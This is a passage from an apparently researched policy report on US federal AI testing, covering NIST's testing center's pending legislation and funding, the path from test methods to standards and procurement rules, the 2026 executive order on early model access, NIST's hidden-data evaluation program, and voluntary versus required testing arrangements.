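None of the four texts is known to have passed either chamber by early December 2026. H.R. 9363 has advanced furthest, but it had not reached the House floor by mid-September, and there is no sign of a vote since. Obernolte and Babin had put off deciding the center's funding level until the bill was closer to a floor vote.

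S. 3952 went to the Senate Commerce Committee on 26 February, according to Congress.wiki (2026), another unofficial tracker, and appears to have stayed there. The committee approved the 2024 version by voice vote when Cantwell chaired it. Cruz, who objected to that version, now chairs the committee and largely decides which bills it considers. Cantwell may have turned her attention to her broader framework, which addresses "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

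H.R. 8516 seems not to have advanced since its introduction on 27 April. The Great American AI Act is still a discussion draft, and its sponsors have since turned to the FRONTIER Act.

The annual defense bill offers a faster route. By mid-October it had passed the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). The U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Houchin proposed in June, would have added a program to protect AI data centers. It would have required the Defense Department to consult the head of the testing center, but it would not have written the center into law.

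There is no clear evidence that anyone has tried to attach one of the four texts to this year's defense bill. House and Senate negotiators could still add one to the final version, as the Senate sponsors hoped in 2024. Unless they do so or Congress votes very quickly, H.R. 9363, S. 3952 and H.R. 8516 will all expire on 3 January 2027.

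## How much money Congress authorizes and how much it provides

The annual spending act for commerce, justice and science funds the federal AI testing center and gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. The President has requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, and Obernolte has tried to authorize $100 million a year. The center cannot spend either amount until Congress provides the money in another spending act.

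### The money for fiscal 2026

House and Senate negotiators gave NIST instructions in the joint explanatory statement that accompanies the act. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the statement as requiring NIST to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on AI research and measurement science, of which "up to $10,000,000" is for work through the center. The $55 million is a minimum, so descriptions of it as "up to $55 million" are wrong. The $10 million is a maximum, and the statement sets no minimum for the center.

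This statement has more force than an ordinary committee report. According to Federal Budget IQ, agencies have to follow it, send Congress a spending plan within 45 days of enactment, and get the committees' approval before cutting any program the statement lists. The center has less protection under these rules than the $55 million does, because its share could be anything from zero to $10 million.

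The act passed the House 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15. It combined three spending bills, so the votes are not evidence of members' views on AI testing.

Funding for NIST's AI program rose in 2026, while total funding for NIST's laboratories fell. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists $51.0 million for the program in 2025 and $56.0 million in 2026. The program grew from 81 positions to 93, while the research account that contains it shrank from 2,675 to 2,450. Basic measurement science and calibration lost about $57 million, partly because quantum science and biotechnology also gained funding.

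An appropriation also differs from what an agency spends in a year. In fiscal 2025, NIST obligated $38.2 million of the $51.0 million it had for AI, or 75 percent, compared with 97 percent for quantum science and 98 percent for biotechnology. An obligation is a binding commitment to pay, such as a signed contract.

Unfilled jobs don't explain the difference, because staff time was about 83 percent of positions in all three programs. Contracts, grants or equipment purchases that were delayed until the next year are more likely causes. NIST seems to have kept the money, since it planned to obligate $70.0 million for AI in 2026, $14 million more than the new appropriation. The figures cover the whole AI program, so they don't show whether the center underspent.

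### Why official figures for the center disagree

The budget submission requests $16 million on top of an "existing base of $11 million", for a total of $27 million. *NIST Budget Update*, by NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026), instead shows the center's funding growing from $11.0 million to $28.0 million.

The hearing charter in the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) accounts for the extra million. Of the $17.0 million the whole AI program would gain, $16.053 million would expand the center and $0.947 million would adjust the program's existing budget, mostly for higher pay, benefits and prices. Gates and Szakal appear to have added the full $17.0 million to the center's $11.0 million. The adjustment covers costs across all of NIST's AI work, so $27 million is the better figure for the center.

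NIST doesn't explain why the center starts from $11 million when Congress allowed $10 million. In federal budgeting, a "base" is the current year's amount after adjustments such as the $0.947 million. Adding that adjustment to $10 million gives $10.947 million, which rounds to $11 million. If NIST got the $11 million this way, the $28 million total counts the adjustment twice.

Alternatively, NIST may have found an extra $1 million for the center elsewhere. NIST's AI program received $56.0 million in 2026, exactly $1 million more than the minimum. But the extra money would put the center above its $10 million limit, unless that limit applies only to the expansion of its work. The rounding explanation seems more likely, though it means counting an adjustment meant for the whole AI program as the center's.

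### What the President's request would add and cut

The center's expansion is the only program increase in NIST's 2027 request. NIST would put $11 million of the increase into rapid testing of American and foreign systems. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations aimed at "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values", a goal that would be as hard to measure as Senator Schmitt's "content bias".

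If it gets the increase, NIST aims to publish eight evaluation reports on frontier models in 2027 and 12 a year from 2029. Without the increase, its targets are four in 2027 and five a year from 2029. The increase would cost about $4 million for each additional report in 2027, though some of the money would pay for tests whose results stay confidential. A larger problem than the cost is that the center isn't publishing its research, and more money won't produce public reports until it does.

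The President would meanwhile cut NIST's laboratory programs from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, or by 14 percent. Biotechnology would lose $20.4 million after the adjustment for costs, and cybersecurity and privacy would lose $4.5 million. The center needs to understand these subjects to test for biological and cyber threats. The request keeps all the positions in both programs, so the center could still consult their scientists, but the programs would have less money for contracts, supplies and equipment.

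The cut to NIST as a whole looks far larger than the cut to its laboratories. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026) shows the agency's total falling from $1,847.1 million to $853.9 million. About two-thirds of that reduction, $663.2 million, comes from leaving out the earmarks Congress added for 2026. Those earmarks were for research and construction projects, and they totaled 66 times the amount Congress allowed for the center.

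The House has proposed $274.6 million in NIST earmarks for 2027. They include $772,700, at one member's request, for Hawaii Pacific University's AI cybersecurity laboratory. That amount is nearly 8 percent of the center's maximum funding for 2026.

### The House and Senate bills for 2027

On 21 April, before appropriators wrote their bills, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organizations asked the House Appropriations Committee's leaders to increase funding for both NIST and the center. The signatories were advocacy groups, universities and companies, and they didn't specify an amount.

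The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026) and reported it to the House two days later as H.R. 8845. In its announcement, the committee promises investment in AI but gives no figure for the center.

The House figures for NIST leave little room for an increase. Gates and Szakal put the laboratory programs at $725.4 million under the House bill, $3.8 million less than the President requested. The House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary* puts the cut from 2026 at $119 million. If the House gave the center its full $27 million, NIST would have to cut its other laboratory work slightly more than the President proposed. The committee did protect another part of NIST by rejecting the President's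 plan to end the $175 million program that advises small manufacturers.

The Senate moved more slowly because its appropriators could not agree on how much to spend overall. Federal Budget IQ's *FY27 Appropriations More Delays Expected* reports that Senator Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, postponed markups until 25 June while she negotiated with Senator Patty Murray, the committee's senior Democrat. Murray complained that Collins's totals favored military spending over families. Collins could not overrule her because Republicans need some Democratic votes to get a spending bill past a filibuster.

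The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its bill on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year, as a draft marked "in preparation for markup". The committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81.06 billion for all the agencies the bill covers, compared with $77.34 billion in the House. Its introduction supports AI research at NIST and two other agencies but doesn't set an amount for the center. The larger total gives senators more room to pay for an expansion, but the same money also has to fund NASA, the Justice Department and the 2030 census.

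There was no sign of a final 2027 act by early December. Until one passes, any stopgap would normally keep the center's funding near its 2026 level. If the President signed the act in late January, as he did in 2026, the center would have only about eight months of the fiscal year left to fill 34 new positions.

### How much the bills would authorize

The proposals that would write the center into law authorize very different sums. The amount for the Great American AI Act draft comes from the summary that Trahan's office published.

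| Text | Amount per year | Fiscal years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 8516 (Lieu) | $10 million | 2027 | $10 million |
| H.R. 9363 (Obernolte) | $20 million | 2027 to 2032 | $120 million |
| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment to H.R. 9363 | $100 million | 2027 to 2032 | $600 million |
| Great American AI Act draft | $100 million | 2027 to 2029 | $300 million |

The $20 million that H.R. 9363 would authorize is twice what the center could receive in 2026, but $7 million less than the President has requested for 2027. Appropriators can exceed an authorized amount. House rules let members object when they do, but the House often waives those rules. Still, opponents of an increase could cite the $20 million as the level the center's own supporters chose.

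At the June 2026 markup, Obernolte called the amount in his own bill "insufficient" for the center's responsibilities and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, Roll Call reported. He then withdrew it, conceding that nobody could yet know how much the center needed. Babin, the committee's chair, said he also favored more than $20 million but didn't want the authorization to "undermine future progress on the bill". Withdrawing the amendment kept the committee unanimous but left the amount unchanged.

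Obernolte and Trahan had put the same $100 million figure in their draft three weeks earlier. But the draft's center would have much more to do, including licensing private auditors, so the money would not go as far as it would under H.R. 9363. Obernolte's uncertainty was reasonable, because the center's costs depend on how many models it tests, how thoroughly it tests them, and whether developers or the national laboratories provide the computers, and none of these was settled in June.

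The $120 million total for H.R. 9363 also overstates what the bill would support. If the President signed it in early January, its section on the center would expire about three months into fiscal 2032. Counting only a quarter of that year's $20 million brings the total to about $105 million. If a later Congress passed the same text after September 2027, the section would last through all of fiscal 2032, but the first year's authorization would have gone unused.

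### What $10 million and $100 million would buy

NIST itemizes the $16.1 million expansion in enough detail to estimate what other amounts would buy. The table scales each item proportionally to totals of $10 million and $100 million.

| Item | NIST's request | At $10 million | At $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, in full-time equivalents | 25 | 16 | 156 |
| Pay and benefits | $5.1 million | $3.2 million | $31.7 million |
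| Research and development contracts | $3.0 million | $1.8 million | $18.5 million |
| Other purchased services | $2.7 million | $1.7 million | $16.9 million |
| Communications and utilities | $1.9 million | $1.2 million | $11.9 million |
| Equipment | $1.8 million | $1.1 million | $11.4 million |
| Grants, supplies, travel and the rest | $1.5 million | $1.0 million | $9.6 million |

The request covers 34 positions but only 25 full-time equivalents, because NIST expects the jobs to be vacant for about a quarter of the first year. Pay would take a larger share of the budget once NIST filled them all.

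Each full-time employee costs about $200,000 a year in pay and benefits. If a center spent its entire annual budget on staff, it could employ about 50 people with $10 million or about 500 with $100 million. These are upper limits, because a center also has to pay for computers and test data.

They also assume that NIST can hire at government rates. Its planned salaries for scientists and engineers range from $143,913 to $169,279, and Kratsios has said that such people can easily earn more in industry. If the center had to pay twice as much per person, $10 million would cover only 25 employees.

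Computing is harder to estimate because NIST doesn't list it separately. It could fall under equipment, purchased services, or communications and utilities. If the center spent all the money in the table for equipment, communications and utilities on renting AI chips at a hypothetical $3 per chip per hour, it could run about 90 chips all year on a $10 million budget and about 900 on a $100 million budget. At $6 an hour, it could run half as many. By comparison, MITRE's Federal AI Sandbox has 248 chips.

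When a developer gives the center access to a closed model, the center can send it questions while it runs on the developer's computers. The center has to find computers for open-weight models and for any model a developer lets it run privately. Using a national laboratory's computers may not save money, since the Senate's testbed provisions would normally require NIST to pay for the time.

$10 million is enough for a small team to evaluate a few important models, but probably not to test every major release regularly. At $100 million, money might no longer be the main constraint. NIST's whole AI program had 82 full-time equivalents in 2026, so adding 156 for the center would nearly triple it. A program that committed only three-quarters of its money in 2025 might struggle to spend ten times the center's current budget in one year. A gradual increase would be easier to manage, but all the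 multi-year authorizations set the same amount for every year.

### The comparison with Britain

Supporters of a larger budget often point to Britain's AI Security Institute. The Associated Press story on ABC News describes the American center's $10 million as about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, claimed a larger gap, writing that the British institute had "10x more staff and 10x more funding". His statement appears in *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), a set of endorsements for Young and Cantwell's bill from Senator Young's office.

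The two ratios imply British budgets of roughly $80 million and $100 million. Neither statement gives the amount in pounds, the fiscal year or the exchange rate, any of which could explain the difference. Lekas's group signed the April letter asking for more money for the center, so his round number deserves more caution than the Associated Press's. Britain very probably spends several times as much, but neither eight nor ten should be treated as exact.

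The comparison also leaves out American work outside the center. NIST's full AI program received $56.0 million in 2026. A British budget of $80 million to $100 million would be only 1.4 to 1.8 times that amount. This ratio probably understates the gap in testing budgets, because much of NIST's other AI research has little to do with testing the most powerful models. But counting only the center also omits any tests that the national laboratories pay for from their own budgets.

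If Congress appropriated the $27 million the President requested and the British institute's budget stayed the same, the institute would still spend three to four times as much as the center. An appropriation of $100 million would give the center a budget equal to the institute's or somewhat larger.

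## How test results become standards and federal purchasing rules

A larger budget would let NIST run more tests, but a test result doesn't bind anyone on its own. Companies have to take a test into account once an agency writes it into a policy or a contract. That step requires several decisions by people who don't work for each other.

### One measurement, from laboratory to contract

When testers ran the hypothetical claims-sorting system twice on the same 5,000 claims, it sorted 100 of them, or 2 percent, differently. Suppose NIST wants to turn this comparison into a reliability test that any agency could use. Its scientists would first have to settle details, such as whether a claim counts as changed when it only moves a few places in the queue. The table shows what would happen to the test next.

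| Step | Who decides | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Build the test | NIST's scientists | No staff, data or access to the system |
| Repeat it elsewhere | Other laboratories | Results disagree, or nobody pays for the repeat |
| Issue guidance | NIST, after public comment | NIST never finishes the draft, or a new administration changes it |
| Make it a standard | Members of a private standards body | Members can't agree |
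| Require it | The White House budget office or the purchasing agency | Nobody puts it into a policy or contract |

An international standard would probably come from the joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC. Experts, many of them from companies, write the text, and countries vote on it. A final draft needs two-thirds of the participating countries in favor and no more than a quarter of all votes against. NIST says the federal testing center's duties include helping to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards". The United States has one vote, so its influence depends on supplying drafts and experts that other countries find useful. In 2025 NIST began writing "zero drafts", rough texts that standards bodies can build on, rewrite or ignore, and chose AI testing as one of the subjects.

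An agency could copy NIST's method into its contract without waiting for a standard, but it would also have to set a limit. A laboratory can't set that limit, because how much inconsistency claimants should have to put up with is a policy decision for the agency or Congress. If an agency allows at most 3 percent of claims to change between runs, a result of 2 percent on 5,000 claims has a margin of error of about 0.4 points, so the system clearly passes. With the same result on 500 claims, the margin is about 1.2 points, and the true figure could be above the limit. The contract therefore needs to specify the number of claims as well as the limit.

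### NIST's guidance

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, divides an organization's work into four functions. "Govern" means deciding who is responsible, "map" means working out where the system will operate and whom it could harm, "measure" means testing, and "manage" means acting on the results. The framework lists qualities of a trustworthy system, including reliability, security, privacy and fairness, but it contains no ready-made test for any of them, so the benefits agency could follow it faithfully and still not know how to measure reliability.

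NIST has been trying to fill this gap with *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), an August draft that sets out a four-stage method for designing a test around an organization's own goals. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) The organization assembles "events" and "tools" that produce data on "blocks", which relate to what it wants to measure. For the benefits agency, an event might be sorting the old claims, a tool might be a log of the recommendations caseworkers accept, and a block might be reliability. NIST invited comments until 6 October and specifically sought them from procurement specialists, who would have to use the resulting reports.

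The federal testing center writes narrower guides. Its draft on automated benchmarks, which are sets of questions that a computer gives and scores, was open for comment until the end of March 2026. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the center acknowledged that consistent practices for valid and reproducible tests "are only beginning to emerge". On 24 November the center released a draft on measuring uplift, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much an AI system improves what people can do. A tester might give one group of volunteers a model and another group only a search engine, then compare how far each gets with a laboratory procedure.

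Guidance is also the step most exposed to a change of president. The July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy, recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the risk framework, according to the House Science Committee. Removing them wouldn't change any test method, but an agency that uses the framework as a checklist might no longer think to order a test comparing error rates between groups of claimants.

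### What the law requires of agencies

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies where they need standards to carry out their policies. An agency may depart from this rule if using the standard would be illegal or impractical, but its head must explain why to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB's Circular A-119, last revised in 2016, applies the rule to purchasing as well as regulation. Under the circular, a consensus body must be open to interested parties, balance their interests, follow due process, hear appeals, and seek general agreement, though not unanimity.

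Congress wanted agencies to stop paying for their own standards when industry already had good ones, and it wanted vendors to stop making special products for the government. The rule works well for things like electrical plugs, but it has less effect on AI testing because the law requires nothing where no suitable standard exists. A 2026 NIST report on how to judge whether AI standards achieve their goals lists testing methods and metrics among the AI standards that people urgently need. GovCIO's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards* summarizes the report's conclusion that existing standards often lack clear metrics. A standard that only told vendors to "assess reliability regularly" would be easy to agree on but nearly useless in the benefits agency's contract. The agency could reject it under the circular for not meeting its needs.

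### The rules on buying and using AI

OMB set the main rules for agencies in two memoranda of April 2025. Under the memorandum on using AI, a system is "high-impact" when its output is the principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly serious effects on people. Before an agency uses such a system, it must run tests that reflect the expected real-world results, assess the system's impact, and arrange for monitoring and human oversight. If the agency can't examine the model or its data, it must test another way, such as by querying the system and studying the answers. The agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements in particular cases.

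The claims system would very probably be high-impact if it paid claims automatically. Its status is less clear if it only chooses which claims a caseworker reads first. Either way, OMB set no passing score and prescribed no test method, so the agency could use NIST's reliability test, a vendor's test, or a new one designed by its own staff.

The memorandum on purchasing tells agencies to write contracts that let them keep checking a system's performance after they buy it. It also bars vendors from training commercial models on the government's non-public data without the agency's consent. For the benefits agency, the right to keep testing may be more useful than any test before purchase, since the vendor can replace the underlying model at any time.

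For language models, the purchasing rule came before any agreed test. An executive order of July 2025 directs agencies to buy only models that follow principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The House Science Committee notes that developers may comply with the neutrality requirement by releasing information about a model, such as its evaluations. In December 2025 OMB told agencies to write the principles into their contracts. Disclosure is a sensible approach because there is no standard measure of neutrality, but it leaves each agency to decide what the evaluations prove.

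The most direct link between NIST's testing center and federal buyers is the center's March 2026 agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the whole government. The agreement concerns USAi, a platform where GSA says federal employees can try several companies' models "prior to making procurement decisions". MeriTalk reported that the center will choose benchmarks for GSA, interpret the results and run hands-on tests. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) also announces plans for guidelines on testing before deployment and tools for measuring performance afterward.

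This route skips the standards body. It is quicker, and a single buyer for the whole government can get vendors' attention. But it gives vendors, small testing firms and the public less chance to object to a bad method than the consensus process would. FedScoop quotes GSA's administrator, Edward Forst, as saying the partnership is "strengthening how the federal government deploys AI". The stated aim is faster adoption, so it is worth watching whether GSA ever drops a popular model because of a test.

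### The AI Action Plan

The plan recommends that NIST, its testing center, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation develop a national "ecosystem" for AI evaluations. The center would lead evaluations of national security risks from the most powerful models and publish resources so that agencies can "conduct their own evaluations". The Energy Department and the science foundation would invest in testbeds where researchers can try AI systems in secure, realistic settings, in fields such as farming, transportation and healthcare. The plan also suggests that regulators explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI.

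The plan presents these testbeds partly as a way to bring new products to market, which distinguishes them from the testbeds in the Senate bills. A company can benefit from trying out a robotic harvester on a test farm even if nobody measures the harvester's failures. The plan separately recommends regulatory sandboxes, where developers could test AI tools quickly and share their results openly. Because the plan is a statement of policy, it provides no money, and a president can replace it without asking Congress.

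### Early access under the June 2026 executive order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order on advanced AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework. The benchmark would measure models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and related work, and the NSA's director would use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The framework would let developers give the government access to those models.

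The government would have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, describes this as 30 days before deployment, but the partners may get access well before the public does. If a developer planned to give a model to selected banks and utilities on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, the government could have it from about 1 September. Thirty days is enough time to run existing tests but short for developing new ones, so early access is most useful to an agency that already has its methods ready.

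Trump had withdrawn an earlier version amid concerns that it could make American AI less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster. That version allowed 90 days. Sean Cooksey of the lobbying firm BGR (2026), a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter period "a minor win for the tech industry" and said companies still feared that the voluntary system would later become mandatory. The order states that its section on these models does not authorize any licensing or preclearance requirement.

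The administration argues that more capable models raise security problems that neither companies nor agencies can handle alone. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contrasts the administration's industry partnership with what it calls Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". The argument is persuasive for cybersecurity, because a hospital or water utility that gets a model early can use it to find and repair its own weaknesses before attackers get it.

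Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, supported the testing but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled" (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Warner Statement on Trump’s AI Executive Order*, 2026). He noted that his committee had included NSA testing of frontier models in its intelligence bills in each of the last three years, and that Trump's allies had resisted it in 2024 and 2025. He said the order couldn't make up for years of cuts to federal cybersecurity.

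Warner is right that the idea wasn't new, but he somewhat overstates the similarity to Biden's 2023 order. That order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results, while Trump's makes participation voluntary. Warner raised a more serious concern about misuse, saying he would watch for signs that the administration was using the partnerships to pressure companies into changing their products or terms of service for partisan ends. His office pointed to the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over restrictions on military use. Nobody has shown that the administration has used the testing partnerships this way, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if it had.

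The administration met its 1 August deadline for the framework but wouldn't disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished in September. In mid-October, Conner was still asking which models it covers, and called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). The text of the order doesn't go that far, though a company that depends on federal contracts may not feel entirely free to refuse. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that the country shouldn't accept high-stakes AI on "institutional faith" alone.

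The order gives NIST only a consulting role, less than a year after the AI Action Plan put NIST's center in the lead on national security evaluations. A wholly classified benchmark can't become a standard, because other laboratories can't repeat it. There are good reasons to classify questions about cyberattacks, since attackers could learn from them and developers could train on them. But an agency can still publish the method and the scores, as another part of NIST is trying to do.

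### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

NIST began the AI Technology Evaluation, a hidden-data program, in July 2026. The program belongs to NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division, which is separate from the testing center. Any organization that accepts the rules can take part. NIST will test models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows (NIST, 2026). In the early phases it will choose datasets by how easy they are to add and how much good they might do. The first evaluations were due to start in August, according to Defense One (2026).

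Data providers get careful measurements of leading models on their own task without running a test themselves. As a data provider, the benefits agency could hand over its old claims to learn which model sorts them best, but it would want to ask about security first. NIST's *FAQs* say that submissions will be protected as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive government data, but the program's road map lists sufficient security for such data as a goal for the finished program.

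NIST's *AITE Overview* describes three tests, and NIST's *AITE Test Results* gave scores in mid-August for one unnamed "example model". Lower scores are better in all three. The last column, which doesn't come from NIST, gives the score of a model that always gave the same answer regardless of the image.

| Test | The model's task | Items | Example model | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
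| Quantum dots | Estimate the chances that an image shows no dot, one dot or two | 641 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Genomics | Judge whether software identified genetic variants correctly | 10,000 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Public safety | Say whether three video frames show an emergency | 3,000 | 0.07 | 1.00 |

On genomics, the example model did worse than a program that always answers "yes". The quantum comparison is less certain because it assumes that each image has a single correct label and that NIST averages the squared error over the three probabilities. If NIST adds the squared errors instead, a constant guess would score 0.67 and the example model would look respectable. Including these baselines would make a leaderboard much easier to interpret.

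A scoring formula can include a policy choice that isn't obvious, such as how heavily the public safety score counts false alarms relative to misses. NIST's *Public Safety Visual Event Recognition* (2026) defines this score as the miss rate plus a weight times the false alarm rate. The weight is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss, multiplied by the number of ordinary scenes for each emergency. NIST sets the cost of a false alarm at 20 and the cost of a miss at 1. It assumes that 1 percent of scenes are emergencies, which means 99 ordinary scenes for each one, so the weight is 20 × 99, or 1,980.

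With that weight, a single false alarm in 3,000 items would add at least 0.66 to the score, so the example model's 0.07 would mean it raised no false alarms and missed about 7 percent of emergencies. But NIST may have swapped the two numbers, because this weight treats a needless look at some pictures as 20 times worse than a missed fire. If a miss counts as 20 and a false alarm as 1, the weight falls to 4.95.

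An invented model that misses 20 percent of emergencies and never raises a false alarm scores 0.20 with either weight. A second invented model misses only 2 percent but raises a false alarm in 1 percent of ordinary scenes. It scores 0.07 with the swapped weight but 19.82 with the published one, which ranks it far behind the first model. In 10,000 scenes, the second model would catch 18 more emergencies than the first but raise 99 false alarms, a trade most dispatchers would surely accept.

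### Why NIST withholds the data

Leaked questions can raise a score noticeably. Suppose a model can solve 80 percent of the questions on a 1,000-question test without having seen them, but 300 of them were in its training data with their answers. If it has memorized all 300 answers and solves 80 percent of the other questions, it scores 86 percent. The extra six points don't measure how it would do on new questions. When NIST keeps the whole dataset to itself, the model has to work out every answer, and the score stays at about 80 percent.

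This protection works only if NIST runs the model in its own closed environment, because a developer who answered from its own servers could keep the questions. NIST must also keep the roles of dataset supplier and model developer separate within each test, because a company that filled both would already know the answers. Repeated attempts can also inflate a score, even if no questions leak. If a developer submitted 20 versions that each had an independent 80 percent chance of answering each question correctly, luck alone would put the best score about 2.4 points too high. Limiting entries or occasionally using new questions would deal with this.

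Secrecy also doesn't make a test realistic. The public safety images come from scripted videos, mostly filmed at a distance, so a model might do worse on a smoky street at night. NIST warns that a score is not an endorsement and that results on its few tasks shouldn't be expected to carry over to new data. For example, the benefits agency would learn little about how well a model handles benefit claims from its score on quantum dots.

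NIST plans to post the results of every submitted system with the organization's name, the score and its uncertainty. A developer that does badly can't keep the result private, as it might after an evaluation by the federal testing center, but it can choose not to enter. The program's road map includes an eventual total of hundreds of tests, but in August the results pages listed only the example model, so it was too early to know whether leading developers would take part.

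### Whether standards can keep up with models

A common complaint is that standards move too slowly for AI. The Chinese developer Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model on 16 June 2026 and the next version, GLM-5.3, on 14 August, 59 days later, according to NIST. NIST's comment period for the TEVV-Athlon draft alone lasted 60 days. ISO usually allows 18 months to three years to develop a new standard.

NIST's own work offers good evidence that methods last much longer than the models they measure. The public safety formula comes from NIST's speaker recognition tests, which began in the 1990s and measured whether software could tell voices apart. The 2026 document still contains a stray phrase about "matching the target individual". For years those tests weighted a miss ten times as heavily as a false alarm, another hint that the new numbers are reversed. The formula has outlived several generations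 of technology because misses and false alarms matter in all of them.

Senator Cantwell described standards as "a way for the industry to move fast" at the September 2025 hearing, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's transcript. A vendor does save time if one reliability test satisfies every agency, but not during the years when the standard is still a draft.

The complaint is stronger for AI agents, which take many actions in a row on live systems. The claims test works because testers can give the software the same claim twice. An agent that books travel or repairs a network changes the conditions it works in, so a second run may be a different test. Methods for measuring agents are also newer, and if a standards body adopted one too early, agencies could have to use it or explain to OMB why they didn't.

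For everyday government software, the delay is easier to manage if the standard covers only the method. The benefits agency could keep its test claims and its 3 percent limit in the contract and change both when the vendor changes the model.

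## Voluntary tests, required tests and private auditors

An agency can refuse to buy a model that does badly in a test, but it can't keep the developer from selling the model to everyone else. The developer's legal duties determine whether the government can stop a release and what a public testing facility does. If testing is voluntary, the facility works with whatever access developers choose to give it. If developers may not release a model without a government test, release depends on the facility. If developers must hire private auditors, the facility mainly writes the testing methods and supervises the auditors.

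In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to release a model on 1 March. In February, testers give the model 20 simulated company networks to attack, and it breaks into three without human help. With so few trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 38 percent. The developer points out that the three networks it breached all ran outdated software. The testers want another month. The table shows who would have a say under three arrangements.

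| Arrangement | Who has access | Who pays | Who sees the result | Who can stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary test at the federal center | The center, on the developer's terms | Mostly taxpayers | The center and the developer | The developer |
| Required government test, as in the SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Presumably taxpayers | The government and the developer | The Commerce Secretary |
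| Private audit, as in the Great American AI Act draft | A licensed auditor that the developer hires | The developer | The developer, the federal center, and state attorneys general who ask | A court, if the developer breaks the law |

### Tests by agreement

The federal center, then called the AI Safety Institute, made its first agreements with developers in August 2024. NIST announced that Anthropic and OpenAI would each give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The June 2026 executive order added a second voluntary channel, for cybersecurity. According to Goryachev's (2026) blog post, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, White House officials went through the order's framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August. Goryachev also writes that companies that submit models get protection for their intellectual property in return.

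Under either arrangement, the hypothetical developer could bring in the testers in January, in late February or not at all. It could also go ahead on 1 March while they were still asking for more time. The testers have leverage mainly because the developer wants something from them, such as classified expertise or the right to tell customers that it cooperated.

The government may have more say in practice than the agreements give it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a company could release an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford write in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the bill would "in effect" formalize what the Trump administration already does. Under an informal veto, the developer has no published criteria to meet and no decision to appeal, and the public can't tell whether officials objected to a safety problem or to something else.

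### The September 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy the most powerful models should have four layers of protection:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behavior during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
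- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that does the same
- an independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

None of these layers involves a government laboratory. In the hypothetical case, the auditor would report the three break-ins to a committee of the developer's board. Independent directors can tell a chief executive to wait, but they answer to shareholders, who may not want to fall a month behind a competitor.

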